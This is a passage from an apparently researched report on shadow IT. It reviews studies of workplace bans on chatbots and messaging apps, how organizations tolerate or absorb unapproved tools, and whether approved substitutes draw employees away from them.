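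So the ban did not halve the output of Italian programmers, and the first version is not good evidence that it did. The gain for less experienced programmers is also a poor argument for banning AI today. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these programmers did better without ChatGPT because its answers to programming questions were often wrong and beginners had trouble noticing, or because it distracted them. AI tools now write code far better than they did in early 2023, so losing them would probably reduce a programmer's output much more.

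The evidence on circumvention is more consistent. Both versions report that Italian interest in ways around the ban rose suddenly. On the first working day, Google searches for tools that disguise a user's location were 52 points higher, on a 100-point index, than the researchers would have expected without the ban. They fell back over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they were looking for. Over the first working week, use of one anonymity service was about 9% higher.

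These data cover all internet users in Italy, so they cannot show how many programmers got around the ban. Bolici and colleagues found the same interest in about 15,000 posts on the social network X, along with a largely negative view of the ban. But they selected posts that contained "ChatGPT" and at least one of ten other keywords, including words for blocking, alternatives and a common means of circumvention. People looking for a way around the ban were bound to be prominent in that sample.

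Italy's authority acted against OpenAI, not against users, so its ban amounted to a technical block without monitoring or penalties for individuals. An employer can add both. Many Italians seem to have used circumvention tools to get around the block, but many employers forbid those tools on their own devices and networks. An employer cannot, however, make ChatGPT unavailable on an employee's private phone. The Italian ban also lasted only four weeks and left other AI tools available, so programmers could switch tools or wait. A permanent ban on all AI tools would give employees a stronger reason to break it.

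### Covert use of chatbots at work

Some employers have banned all generative AI. For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals between May 2024 and February 2025. Eight worked for companies that prohibited these tools, and five of the eight admitted to using them secretly. Three interviewees described using AI on a personal laptop but not on company devices.

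Programmers who used screen readers had much more to lose from a ban than most programmers. A screen reader reads out the contents of a screen, so it takes a long time to get through a thousand lines of code. One interviewee said that searching a file of that length for an error could take a whole day, whereas ChatGPT would point to the missing parentheses on line 998. Others used AI to describe diagrams and screenshots from colleagues. Without it, they had to ask a sighted colleague repeatedly, which some feared would damage their reputation.

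The sample was small and its members had unusually strong needs, so the five who broke the ban do not establish a rate of 63% for employees in general. Some of the other three may also have broken it without saying so in their interviews.

The interviews show how a ban can reduce use without ending it. One person promised to "try my best to not use it" unless an inaccessible tool left no other option. The ban probably ended that employee's casual uses but not the urgent ones. An employer might welcome the reduction but would not know which uses remained or what data they involved.

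People were also secretive with employers that allowed some AI. One participant described a planned use only in general terms, fearing that more detail would lead to restrictions. A company that wants to know how its staff use AI has to convince them that they will not lose access to the tool if they answer honestly.

Cha and colleagues recommend that employers make exceptions for employees who need AI to do their jobs on equal terms. This would remove an unfairness in uniform bans, because a blind programmer loses a large part of the working day under a rule that only inconveniences a sighted one. It would also remove one of the most convincing excuses for breaking the rule.

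### Private messages at banks and the Pentagon

Bans on private messaging in American finance are older than bans on chatbots. US law requires securities firms to keep records of their business communications. Firms could not archive private text messages or conversations on apps such as WhatsApp, so they told employees not to use them for business, but many did anyway.

In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The business also paid $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives trading. Managing directors and other senior supervisors had used their personal devices for business messages, although they were responsible for preventing their staff from doing so. In September 2022, another 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in total for similar failures,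 and the CFTC ordered 11 institutions to pay more than $710 million.

These bans were clear and well justified, but the firms did not enforce them. The messages were on private phones, and the managers who should have noticed them were often taking part. An employee whose boss messages them about a deal on WhatsApp will hardly expect to get into trouble for replying, and might well think it riskier to refuse.

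After the settlements, the firms began to improve their procedures. They also agreed to hire compliance consultants to review how they preserved messages from personal devices and dealt with employees who broke the rules. The penalties gave senior management a strong reason to care about a rule it had neglected. It is harder to tell how much employees changed. The SEC announced a further $393 million in penalties against 26 firms in August 2024, but such cases cover several years of past conduct, so they may concern messages sent before the firms tightened enforcement. A fall in the number of cases would not prove that employees had changed either, since those who have learned to be careful leave less evidence for investigators to find.

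The US Department of Defense had a similar problem with Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In December 2025 its Inspector General reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department policy by using the app on a personal phone to send non-public information about a military operation. The Inspector General treated this as one instance of a department-wide problem. The department had no approved messaging service that offered what staff needed, so disciplining one official would not have given the others a secure way to send urgent messages.

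### Less use or less visibility

An organization usually judges a ban by the use it can still see, which can be misleading. Suppose 100 employees use a chatbot on company laptops. After the ban, 40 stop using it, 45 move to private devices and 15 carry on as before. The company's logs show an 85% drop in users, although the real drop is 40%. The 45 who moved may also pose a greater risk than before, because the company can no longer see what they upload or warn them about a particular file.

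An anonymous survey before and after the ban would give a better estimate of use than detection alone, though some people will not trust its anonymity. Requests for official tools are another clue. Some employees who have stopped using a chatbot that saved them several hours a week should be asking for a replacement, so if detected use collapses and nobody asks for one, the company should suspect that employees are still using the chatbot.

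A ban is most likely to reduce use when employees don't need the tool for their jobs, as in the social media experiment. It also helps if employees can see the harm for themselves, as the medical manufacturer's staff could, or if the employer has specific evidence of harm, like the breaches that influenced the financial executives. Whether employees expect to be caught seems to matter more than how severely they would be punished, but detection has to cover the places where they would use the tool. This is easier for a few locked-down systems that hold the organization's most sensitive data than for every document an employee might photograph or retype.

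When employees still need a prohibited tool and can use a private device instead, a ban mainly makes their behavior harder for the organization to see. The blind programmers were in this position, because obeying would have made their work much slower. The problem is worse when managers break the rule themselves, as they did at the banks, because employees learn that the rule is not serious and that the people who should report violations are unlikely to.

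Most real bans will do some of each, and the proportions are unknown. None of these studies followed the same employees from before a ban to after it, or compared similar departments with and without one. An employer could fill part of this gap by introducing a ban in some departments a few months before others and surveying both groups anonymously in the meantime.

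## What happens when an organization looks the other way

Many organizations never ban unapproved tools, and others rarely enforce the ban they have. Toleration can also be a deliberate decision to let employees experiment.

### No rule, an unenforced rule or a free hand

The earlier figure of four in nine organizations without a policy on shadow IT comes from *Shadow IT - A view from behind the curtain* (Silic and Back, 2014). Nine organizations are too few to show how common this is. But the gap in policy tends to reopen with each new technology, because a policy written for USB sticks does not cover chatbots. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) describes workers turning to outside AI tools while their employers' training and oversight lag behind. Good evidence on workplaces without any AI policy is hard to find, partly because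 many employees do not know whether their employer has one.

An unenforced rule has a different effect from no rule. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools their employers had banned. If the true share is close to that, many employers are not enforcing their bans. Yet the employees still hid their use, so they presumably expected some trouble if they were found out.

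Senior managers may contribute to weak enforcement. In a survey covered by Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favor speed over AI security controls. Executives who prefer speed may follow the rules themselves, but they are unlikely to look for violations. At the American banks, some supervisors committed violations themselves.

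Deliberate toleration is rarer. For *Exploring the Shadows*, Györy, Cleven and colleagues (2012) interviewed one executive, usually the chief information officer, at each of ten Swiss and German organizations. Only one organization, a university department with 150 users and three IT staff, took a hands-off approach to its technology as a whole. Its head of IT called shadow IT "the main innovation driver" there. The IT staff protected the central systems and relied on users to secure their own equipment. The head of IT said this approach required skilled, responsible users and a high initial investment in security.

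The other nine organizations kept control of software, but all but one of the ten let employees write their own scripts, such as spreadsheet macros. A finance company let its designers have Macs if they handled security and support themselves. The chief information officer of a bank with 22,000 users thought that "a healthy extent" of shadow IT was essential for new ideas. The bank had a budget for integrating scripts that became critical to the business. A government organization had dismissed two people that year for installing their own software.

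The bank's scripts are a borderline case of shadow IT, because the bank allowed scripts in general but may not have known what each one did.

Györy and colleagues did not measure whether the hands-off department got more innovation or more security problems than the others. They did part of the research in the interest of Salesforce.com, which sells online software that business units can buy without involving their IT department.

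### The case for leaving the tools alone

Tolerating an unapproved tool takes almost no effort or money at first. Nobody has to review the tool, block it or pay for a replacement, and employees can start using it the same day. This can be the right decision for small tools. The laboratory spreadsheet that marked expired reagents in red would hardly have justified a formal security review.

Tolerating unapproved tools can also reveal which ones employees want. Silic and Back analyzed a database of unapproved software and found that the most used kinds were greynets (programs such as instant messengers that employees install and run over the company network), content apps and utilities. A company that finds the same file-sharing program on hundreds of computers has reason to ask whether its official one is inadequate. But someone has to look for these programs, and one may be widespread only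 because employees copied each other.

There is little data on what happens when organizations tolerate shadow IT. Klotz and colleagues' categories for governing it include setting policies, training staff, monitoring, and fixing the official systems, but not leaving the tools alone. A third of their 107 studies mention productivity gains and a third mention security or privacy risks, but these are effects of the tools, regardless of how the organization responded. Toleration is also hard to study because an organization usually leaves no record of when it began ignoring a tool, whereas researchers can compare the months before and after a ban.

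### How toleration goes wrong

Looking the other way saves less effort than it seems to, because the organization has only put off finding out what its employees depend on. The doctoral thesis *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, 2016) describes a large company that gave employees very little network storage and no official way to back up files on their laptops. Teams and individuals used drives they had bought themselves. Some were unencrypted, and some were kept in employees' homes. Staff also used outside services such as Dropbox to work on documents together.

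Each of these solutions made sense for the team that chose it, but together they left the company relying on storage it had never listed. If someone had lost a drive holding the only copy of a project, the company would have found out too late.

Toleration also weakens the written rule. In the earlier example, the analyst chose to wait two weeks for approval because that option was worth 15 hours to her and the unapproved transcription service was worth only 9. If nobody enforces the rule, she no longer expects a penalty and the service is worth 13 hours, so she still waits. But if she also sees her colleagues ignoring the rule, she may stop feeling uncomfortable about breaking it. The service is then worth 18 hours, and she opens an account. An IT department could therefore speed up its approvals considerably and still lose people to unapproved tools because they no longer care about the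 rule.

### A smaller bonus for the same result

Employees in a tolerant organization may still be penalized for using an unapproved tool, even if the IT department never acts. In the experiment by Allen and colleagues, 526 business students played a regional director who had to set a bonus of 0 to 33% of salary for a store manager earning $64,000 a year. The students were randomly assigned to read that the manager used either the corporate information system or one he had developed himself, and that his store had either beaten or missed its profit target. The two systems had the same features, but the homemade one lacked the IT staff's approval, which company policy required.

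| Store's result | Average bonus, corporate system | Average bonus, unapproved system |
|---|---|---|
| Beat its target | 16.6% of salary | 15.2% of salary |
| Missed its target | 11.7% of salary | 10.5% of salary |
| All stores | 14.3% of salary | 13.2% of salary |

The manager with the unapproved system lost about 1.1% of his salary, or roughly $700. The difference between the two managers was statistically significant overall, but only marginally so when successful and unsuccessful stores were tested separately. Allen and colleagues had predicted that he would get a larger bonus than the other manager when the store did well, because the students would credit his initiative, but they found no sign of this.

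The profit target affected the bonus over four times as much as the choice of system, so a tool that greatly improves results could still raise a manager's bonus. Suppose a manager has a 50% chance of beating the target with the corporate system. On the students' figures, his expected bonus is about 14.2% of salary. If he openly uses his own system, it has to raise his chance to about 78% for him to expect the same bonus. If he hides it and his director assumes he uses the corporate system, any improvement in his chance raises his expected bonus.

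Real managers may be more forgiving than the students, who averaged two and a half years of work experience. The students also had no reason to think the homemade system had caused the store's success, and a director who knew it had might well react differently.

Still, the experiment suggests why an organization can depend on unapproved tools for years without hearing about them. An employee who mentions one risks part of a bonus and gains little, while a colleague who says nothing gets the full bonus for the same work. Allen and colleagues point out that employees may then hide the tools from auditors as well. The people who decide on pay and promotion, not just the IT department, would have to promise that nobody will get into trouble.

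### Homemade security

Employees who ignore official security rules may still try to protect information. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company, 108 of whom said they actively protected the information they worked with. When the official protections did not fit their work, many devised their own. The paper calls this shadow security. It includes shadow IT, such as a private USB stick, and the misuse of official systems.

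One employee who had no encrypted USB stick moved files on an ordinary one and then deleted them. Thirty-seven employees felt they had to write down passwords for systems they rarely used, and took some care to protect the list. Thirteen described people using colleagues' accounts because getting access took so long. One new team member waited about four months for access, using other people's logins in the meantime, and got it just before leaving.

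These protections vary in quality. A well-hidden list of passwords may be adequate, but deleting files from a USB stick may not be, because someone who finds the stick can often recover them. An employee who believes the problem is solved sees no reason to look for a better solution or ask for help, which makes a weak protection more dangerous in one respect than knowingly taking a risk.

Line managers were often the ones who allowed such practices. They decided who got access to data and advised their teams on what they could share, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. They may also worry less about security than IT staff do. Klotz and colleagues cite a study in which all ten IT managers raised security threats but only four of ten business managers were concerned about them. Teams can then end up with different rules, and newcomers learn their own team's.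 One employee recalled that "the first trick that was taught to me" when the company's filter blocked files from outside was to have the sender change the file type.

Some employees had tried to report problems. One had told the company that a contractor's laptop still held a director's files, and felt that nobody listened. Eight interviewees said that such reports went unnoticed. When employees stop complaining and work around the rules instead, the security team may take the lack of complaints as proof that the rules work.

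The interviewees had volunteered through a company newsletter and are probably more interested in security than their colleagues, so the figure of 108 out of 118 is likely to be too favorable. This matters less for the main conclusion of Kirlappos and colleagues, that security teams should treat each homemade protection as a sign that an official one does not fit. They advise measuring how much effort a rule demands once it is in force, involving users in its design and training line managers. A security team that looks the other way still faces the risks of shadow security but does not learn which official protections do not fit.

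### What one security team did with the findings

*"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* (2015) found more practices of this kind in a second organization and argued that companies could turn them into workable official ones. Kirlappos then tried this during a six-month placement in the security team of the company where employees had bought their own backup drives.

The interviews there had already shown that people followed rules when it was easy to do so. Employees with lockable drawers were better at clearing their desks. A reliable remote connection reduced the need to keep files on laptops, and a responsive help desk reduced the need to share passwords. Kirlappos proposed eight changes, including a file-sharing system with automatic backups, larger encrypted USB drives and a password manager that worked with all the company's systems.

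The head of security chose to begin with better communication, and the company's security council liked the plan, but little came of it. Telling employees not to use personal drives made no sense when the company had nowhere else for them to put their files, and more server space had to wait for the next year's budget. The person in charge of security communication left for a post abroad, and finding a successor took two months. Most departments would not share the data needed to measure any improvement, and the outside firms that ran much of the IT had no obligation to provide it.

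The placement was short and at a single company, so a longer project with its own budget might have gone better. After Kirlappos left, the security team went back to sending messages without checking their effect. By then it knew which rules employees were breaking and why, but it had not given them the storage they needed to follow those rules.

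## What happens to a tool after the IT department finds it

IT departments often find unapproved tools by accident. A reorganization or a large IT project reveals one, or a tool breaks and its users have to ask for help. The organization then has to decide what to do with the tool, even if that means leaving it where it is.

In *Leaving the Shadow* (2020), Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner reconstructed what became of 27 shadow IT tools. They held 35 interviews with 29 people about tools at 17 companies, 16 German and one Swiss. Some interviewees had built or used the tools, while others were IT managers or consultants who had to deal with them.

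### Four outcomes

The organization first decides whether to discontinue the tool. If it does, it must also decide whether to replace it. If it keeps the tool, it decides whether the IT department will take it over or the business unit will continue to run it, now openly, as business-managed IT.

| Outcome | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Phased out without a replacement | 4 |
| Replaced by another tool | 11 |
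| Continued, taken over by the IT department | 4 |
| Continued, kept by the business unit | 8 |

Discovery ended the use of 15 of the 27 tools. Of the 12 that stayed in use, eight remained with the people who had created or bought them. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the IT department would end up in charge.

These counts do not show how often each outcome happens in general. The researchers asked for cases that interviewees considered critical or revealing, and could only learn about tools people were willing to discuss. A small spreadsheet that an IT manager looked at once and forgot would be unlikely to come up. The cases are also not independent, since one manager at a telecommunications company supplied three of them and one architect at an insurer supplied another three.

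### Flaws and circumstances

Fürstenau and colleagues attribute the outcomes to two kinds of flaws in the tool and four circumstances around it. A tool has a technical deficiency if its technology is outdated or inadequate, or if it connects poorly to other systems. Social deficiencies concern the people and the task. The tool may depend on one employee or an unreliable supplier, lack documentation, or apply business rules incorrectly.

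The first circumstance is scope of use, or how widely people in the organization use the tool. The second is task relevance, or how much the organization depends on the task the tool supports. The third is whether the organization's IT policies are strict or relaxed. The fourth is trust between the business unit and the IT department, which requires them to deal openly with each other and respect each other's abilities.

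The researchers coded each factor as present or absent and looked for combinations shared by at least two tools with the same outcome. They found six combinations, which cover 22 of the 27 tools.

| Outcome | Tools | Deficiencies | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased out | 3 | Technical and social | Small scope, minor task, relaxed policy, no trust |
| Replaced without trust | 5 | Technical and social | Small scope, important task, no trust |
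| Replaced with trust | 4 | Technical and social | Small scope, important task, trust |
| Taken over by IT | 3 | Neither | Large scope, important task, strict policy, no trust |
| Kept by the business unit | 2 | Neither | Large scope, important task, relaxed policy, no trust |
| Kept by the business unit | 5 | Neither | Small scope, important task, relaxed policy, no trust |

All the discontinued tools in the table had both kinds of deficiency, and all the continued ones had neither. Fürstenau and colleagues infer that an organization can often tolerate one kind, because good work in one area makes up for problems in the other, but acts when both occur together. This is plausible, but only three of the 27 tools had just one kind of deficiency, a technical one in each case. One of the three was replaced, one went to the IT department and one stayed with the business unit.

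Hindsight may also make the pattern look neater than it was. The interviewees already knew what had happened to each tool, and people explaining why a company shut down a tool tend to remember its faults.

The other factors help explain what happened next. Among flawed tools, the organization replaced those that supported an important task and dropped the rest. Among sound tools with many users, the IT department took over those under a strict policy, while those under a relaxed policy stayed in the business unit. The comparison between policies rests on five tools. None of the six combinations includes a small, sound tool under a strict policy, so the study does not show whether the IT department would have taken over such tools as well.

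Widely used tools were harder to get rid of. Six of the eight tools with a large scope survived, compared with six of the 19 small ones. The two large tools that did not survive were easier to replace. One, a file-sharing service, had many users but few connections to other systems. The other was a customer database, whose users accepted the official replacement partly because they had built extra Excel sheets to use alongside it, so the company may have replaced one unapproved tool with several smaller ones.

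### Truck computers that nobody replaced

A subsidiary of a German recycling firm wanted to use GPS data to plan its trucks' routes. The firm had no central system for this, and its IT department had neither the resources nor the will to develop one. No strict policy prevented the subsidiary from buying its own, so it hired a consultant with ties to a software company.

The on-board computers were already in the trucks when the IT department got involved. They ran on Windows CE, a version of Windows for small devices that had limited capacity and was soon out of date. The consultant had also set a price too low to sustain. Then the software company went bankrupt, and the subsidiary could not introduce the system as planned.

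The subsidiary did not trust the IT department, which it saw as unresponsive and interested only in costs. But even without any knowledge of recycling, the IT department might have noticed before the purchase that the platform had little future or that the price was unrealistic.

One firm discontinued its route-planning system without replacing it, because it did not consider route planning important enough. It was also about to start a large ERP project and wanted to postpone new investment until that was finished. If the firm then bought route-planning software, the system was really replaced after a delay. The outcome recorded for each tool therefore depends partly on when the researchers asked about it.

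### Replacement with and without the creator

At an IT service firm with about 3,000 employees, someone with practical IT skills had built a Microsoft Access database to automate IT project planning. Its data structure was chaotic and could not be extended, and only its creator fully understood it. Its unreliable data contributed to serious planning failures or near-failures.

The firm replaced the database but did not blame its creator. The creator helped introduce the new system, took ownership of it and was willing to share what they knew about the planning process. This knowledge is easy to lose when a tool is replaced. An undocumented tool may contain years of small decisions about special cases, and a project team with only the old file has to guess why they were made.

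The circumstances were unusually favorable because the creator was an IT person at a company that sells IT services, so the two sides had more in common than a marketing group and a central IT department usually do. Still, inviting the creator takes very little effort, and it gives other employees some reason to think they can disclose a tool without losing all influence over it.

A reinsurance company replaced an underwriting tool in a worse atmosphere. Sales staff used the tool to calculate damage ratios when they closed contracts. It was slow, had homemade connections to the company's data warehouse and depended on outside consultants' knowledge. The business unit had turned to those consultants because it did not believe the IT department could meet its needs. The company replaced the tool as part of its migration to a new version of Excel.

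In other cases of this kind, Fürstenau and colleagues describe a "hostile takeover" that left the distrust unchanged or made it worse. The IT department gets rid of a fragile tool, but the business unit learns that it loses control when a tool is discovered, and it may well hide the next one more carefully.

Five of the nine replacements in the table went ahead without any trust, although the study concludes that trust is necessary for a business unit to accept a replacement. An organization can evidently impose a new system on people who distrust the IT department. The study did not measure whether they then use it willingly or go back to private spreadsheets.

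### Tools that survived

During a reorganization, a mid-sized bank discovered an unapproved system that automatically delivered market data from outside suppliers to its business units. The system worked well and had many users, so shutting it down would have disrupted a good deal of work. The bank also had a policy of bringing scattered systems back under central control, and it transferred this one to the IT department.

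The takeover did not require good relations, since the IT department and the business units had little exchange. How the users felt about it is less clear. The researchers interviewed a project manager, an IT architect and an IT security specialist about this system. The judgment that the team behind the system had performed well came from the project manager, who may have been assessing their own project.

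A much larger bank left a customer management system with its marketing unit. The IT department wanted more control but only managed to add the system to the official list of applications. The marketing unit did not want to disclose its requirements. It blocked any further change to the arrangement and kept developing the system with an outside consultant, which the bank's loose procurement rules allowed.

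The reinsurer with the underwriting tool also had a program that simulated disasters, which allows a closer comparison. The same architect described both tools. Both were small, and in both cases policies were relaxed and the business unit distrusted the IT department. But the simulation had no serious flaws, and the IT department lacked the knowledge to maintain it, so the business unit kept it while the IT department stayed informed.

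In both cases, the business unit kept its tool largely because the IT department was too weak to take it. The large bank's marketing unit might have been the best place for the system, or it might just have been better at office politics. The 27 cases help explain why organizations chose as they did, but not which choices turned out well.

### When business units manage their own tools well

Another set of interviews, held in 2016 and 2017, did cover success. Of the 29 managers interviewed, mostly chief information officers in German-speaking countries, 22 described cases in enough detail to compare. These 22 gave 42 examples of IT run by business units, some secret and some open, and judged whether each had done more good than harm. The examples included single tools and general arrangements.

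The researchers compared four characteristics. A tool was aligned if the IT department had agreed to it or shared the work. It was local if it served one business unit's particular needs or had few connections to other systems. It was simple if it had low complexity or low risk, and volatile if it was temporary or experimental.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the IT department | 27 | 0 |
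| Not aligned | 2 | 13 |

Tools consistently received a positive judgment when they were aligned and local, aligned and simple, or local, simple and volatile. The last combination was judged positively whether or not the IT department had agreed. The first was the most important and covered 25 of the 29 positive cases. All 13 negative cases involved permanent tools that business units had introduced without the IT department.

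A business unit manager had a strained relationship with the IT department and wanted to avoid tedious discussions about security and integration, so the manager hired an outside supplier to build a system for a core business process. The project failed after a year and a half and lost several million euros, and the IT department needed another year to repair the system. In another company, an employee built a small tool that a local process came to depend on. Before leaving, the employee built a time lock into the program, and afterward demanded money for further support.

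The one case behind the third combination was more successful. A business unit needed software for a large customer project and asked the IT department for a proposal. The proposal was expensive and slow because it assumed full integration with the company's ERP system, so the unit bought a standard cloud service with a tablet app instead. The IT department noticed three months later. Employees had to do some steps by hand, but the service was good enough for the length of the project, and even the IT manager who described the case considered it a success.

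The table shows agreement with the IT department almost guaranteeing success, which probably overstates its benefit. Most of the people who judged the cases ran IT departments, so they would tend to think well of arrangements they had approved and to hear about secret tools mainly when those had gone wrong. A secret tool that worked unnoticed for five years and then fell out of use would not be in the table. The researchers acknowledge that chief information officers tend to be more critical of shadow IT than other managers.

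The other characteristics have less support than the three combinations suggest. Every aligned case was positive, so being local or simple could not improve the result. These conditions appear in the combinations because no interviewee described a complex, company-wide tool that a business unit ran with the IT department's agreement. The interviews provide no evidence that such a tool would cause more trouble, though it is reasonable to expect so.

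### Dividing the work

In many of the positive cases, the IT department not only agreed to the tool but also supplied the servers, databases or software platform and managed security and suppliers. The business unit decided what the tool should do and built the parts specific to its work.

Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden worked with four organizations to develop a method for dividing the tasks of running a tool between the business unit and the IT department, described in *Governing Identified Shadow IT by Allocating IT Task Responsibilities*. The method takes account of risk and transaction costs. Transaction costs also help explain why business units create their own tools. If a sales team changes its pricing formula every week, explaining each change to a programmer in another department would take longer than making it. Backing up the database requires no knowledge of the formula, and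 the IT department already does this for other systems. Some tasks may belong with the IT department even if handing them over is inconvenient, because a mistake would do too much damage.

At a German engineering company, the IT department gradually took over parts of an order-management system that engineers had built. The engineers first ran it on their own server and then on rented ones, and uploaded data to the company's main system by hand. As more people began to depend on it, the IT department took over the main servers and built automatic connections. Kopper and colleagues report that managers later decided to transfer the database work and access controls to IT too.

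The engineers remained responsible for the functions for technical drawings and calculations. An IT manager saw no chance of building up the knowledge these required in the IT department, and acknowledged that sales and engineering would be much more complicated without the system. If the IT department had taken over the whole system, it could have kept it running but not improved it.

A German commercial bank turned a similar arrangement into a general rule. The bank began with a small pricing system that some traders had developed with an outside supplier, in close cooperation with the IT department. It was then building a shared environment for such projects, with central security and automatic backups. Business units would have to use this environment and follow rules for testing and documentation.

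The same bank had a platform through which business units could connect their own applications to central data. The IT department managed the technical connections and security, and rules determined which data users could only read and which they could send back to the core systems. The platform automatically recorded each connection, so the IT department did not have to discover these tools later and business units did not have to report each one they built.

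Sharing responsibility for a tool has its own drawbacks. The bank's chief information officer expected some inefficiency and stressed that everyone had to know and respect their responsibilities. A business unit that runs a tool entirely by itself knows who should fix it. When responsibility is shared and a pricing tool shows wrong figures, the traders may blame the database while the IT department blames the traders' formulas, and nobody fixes the problem.

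Klotz's case studies also suggest that shared responsibility is the most favorable option for business-managed IT. Many companies seem to do something similar after discovering a tool. In case studies of three companies, the organization rebuilt the tool or moved some of its tasks to the IT department in 62% of cases. Because that figure combines both responses, it does not show how often the business unit kept a meaningful share of the work.

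### Making shadow IT official policy

Some organizations decide in advance to accept tools that employees choose. In *Influence of Shadow IT on Innovation in Organizations*, Silic, Silic and Oblakovic (2016) studied an international company with 1,500 employees that had written shadow IT into its IT policies. The company encouraged employees to propose their own tools, allowed private devices and set security rules for file sharing. Employees could then openly use services such as Skype to talk to customers who preferred them.

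In effect, the company approved a whole class of tools without waiting to find each one. According to the study, employees then consulted the IT department more, and the department gained influence over how they used the tools.

The company still had to control the tools it had allowed. Its chief information officer thought enforcing the policies was the greatest challenge, and a vice president listed data loss and poor control over intellectual property among the risks. Many of the tools were consumer products whose free versions did not protect data well enough.

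Silic and colleagues conclude that shadow IT is an important source of innovation, but the case is weak evidence for this. It rests on two interviews, 45 minutes with the chief information officer and 38 minutes with the vice president. Both executives had reason to speak well of their own policy. The researchers interviewed no employees who used the tools, and they did not count new products or compare the company's performance before and after the change.

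They also interviewed 15 IT executives elsewhere, one of whom described a more selective policy. Anyone in her organization could develop a mobile app. The IT department checked it for security and privacy problems, put it in the company's app store and tracked how many people downloaded it. If an app became popular, the organization considered making it a company standard. The IT department could do a short check first and save a fuller evaluation for the few apps that people wanted.

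Another executive recalled an employee in the finance department who had used unauthorized programs to automate a process that had involved six people. The application saved a great deal of time and money, and "nobody really questioned" the use of unauthorized programs. Other employees could reasonably conclude that the rule against them applies only to tools that fail. One of the 15 executives rejected the whole approach because no innovation could make up for the risks.

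### Whether an absorbed tool stays fast

After the IT department takes over a tool, changes to it can take longer. If a change that used to take an afternoon has to wait behind other IT projects, users may build their own tool again.

One of the 42 cases suggests that approving a tool need not slow down changes to it. A cloud-based customer management system began as shadow IT. The IT department helped to improve it and connect it to other systems, but the business units went on creating their own reports and workflows, with professional coaching. The system had 12 releases a month, while the company's IT-managed SAP system had two or three a year. But cloud software like this is easier to change than a large ERP system, and there is no figure for how often the business units changed it before approval. The business units also kept much of the work, so the case is weak evidence of what happens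 when an IT department takes over a tool completely.

Researchers have rarely followed a tool for long after its discovery. Fürstenau and colleagues studied each tool at only one point in time. In *From Shadow IT to Business-managed IT and Back Again*, Klotz, Westner and Strahringer (2020) used four cases to trace how responsibility for a tool can shift during its life, and they recommend that researchers and managers account for these changes. A tool that looks successfully absorbed in its first year may lose its users in the third, or return to the business unit when the IT department runs short of staff.

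An organization could check this by comparing how long users waited for a typical change before the handover with how long they wait a year or two later, and by counting how many still use the tool. It may already have these records. If the wait is long and the number of users is falling, it has good reason to ask what people are using instead.

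## Whether approved substitutes draw employees away from unapproved tools

In substitution, an organization gives everyone an approved tool for the same job as the unapproved ones and expects employees to gradually stop using the unapproved ones. It can do this without first discovering which unapproved tools they use. Unlike a ban, substitution lets employees keep the benefit that made them break the rule.

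An approved substitute should be able to draw employees away from an unapproved tool even if it saves them less time. For the analyst with ten weeks of recorded interviews, the unapproved transcription service would save 20 hours, but after set-up, risk and discomfort it is worth only 9 to her. An approved service that worked from the first day would have none of these drawbacks, so she would prefer it if it saved her more than 9 hours in total, or 0.9 hours a week.

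The margin shrinks if the organization has tolerated unapproved tools for years. If the analyst expects no penalty and feels no discomfort, the unapproved service is worth 18 hours to her, and the substitute has to save 1.8 hours a week to match it. If she already has an account set up when her next ten-week project begins, the substitute has to save the full 2 hours a week. An employer can therefore compete with a worse substitute if it supplies one before employees have set up the unapproved service.

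All this assumes she picks only one tool. She might use the approved service for client interviews and her private account for everything else. The approved service would then have a new user, but she would still be using an unapproved tool.

### Permission to use private devices and services

The easiest substitute to provide is permission to keep using the tools employees already have. A bring-your-own-device policy, for example, reduces shadow IT as soon as it takes effect because employees' phones are now approved, but the phones still hold the same files. Any gain in security has to come from the conditions the employer attaches or from changes in how employees behave.

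von Welck, Trenz and colleagues (2017), in *Empowerment and BYOx*, looked for a change in what people intend to do. Their idea was that employees who may choose their own tools feel trusted, and so respect the rules that remain. They recruited 51 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and used the answers of 41 after removing careless ones.

Each participant read one of two randomly assigned stories about an employee called Tom and his manager, Susan. In one story, Susan trusted her team, and employees could use any new program or online service once they had convinced themselves it was harmless. In the other, Susan was a micromanager, and the company banned new programs and services until the IT department approved them. In both stories, a colleague on his way to a customer then asked Tom to send him a presentation through an online service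 Tom had never heard of. Tom agreed, although the presentation contained sensitive financial figures that company rules barred from the cloud.

Participants who had read about the permissive workplace reported a lower intention to break the policy. The paper reports the difference as significant (F = 3.854, p = 0.047), where F compares the gap between the groups with the variation inside them. With two groups and 41 people, however, that F gives a p of about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

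The paper gives no effect size. If the groups were about equal in size, the F value implies a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. A gap that size would be well worthwhile, but the sample is so small that the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to twice as large.

The stories also differed in more than the rule about tools, which a bigger sample would not fix. The permissive Susan explained to her team why their work mattered, and the strict one never did. People may be more loyal to a good manager, whatever the rule. Von Welck and colleagues present the experiment as a feasibility check for a larger study, and it is best read that way.

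The permissive rule also relies on employees to judge whether a service is harmless. Those who trust the company's systems to catch anything dangerous, as some did at the Dutch firm, would be easy to convince that it is.

### App stores and low-code platforms

A company app store is an internal catalogue of programs that the IT department has already approved. Any employee can install them within minutes without a separate request, which makes the official route much shorter.

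Beimborn and Palitza (2013), in *Enterprise App Stores for Mobile Applications*, describe reduced shadow IT as one of the main benefits of such a store. They interviewed eight people at a global software company that had one: two administrators, two app developers, two users and two managers. All eight expected shadow IT to largely disappear if a company offered checked apps and had clear rules for private devices. However, nobody counted unapproved apps before or after the store opened, and Beimborn and Palitza acknowledge that the benefits still need proof.

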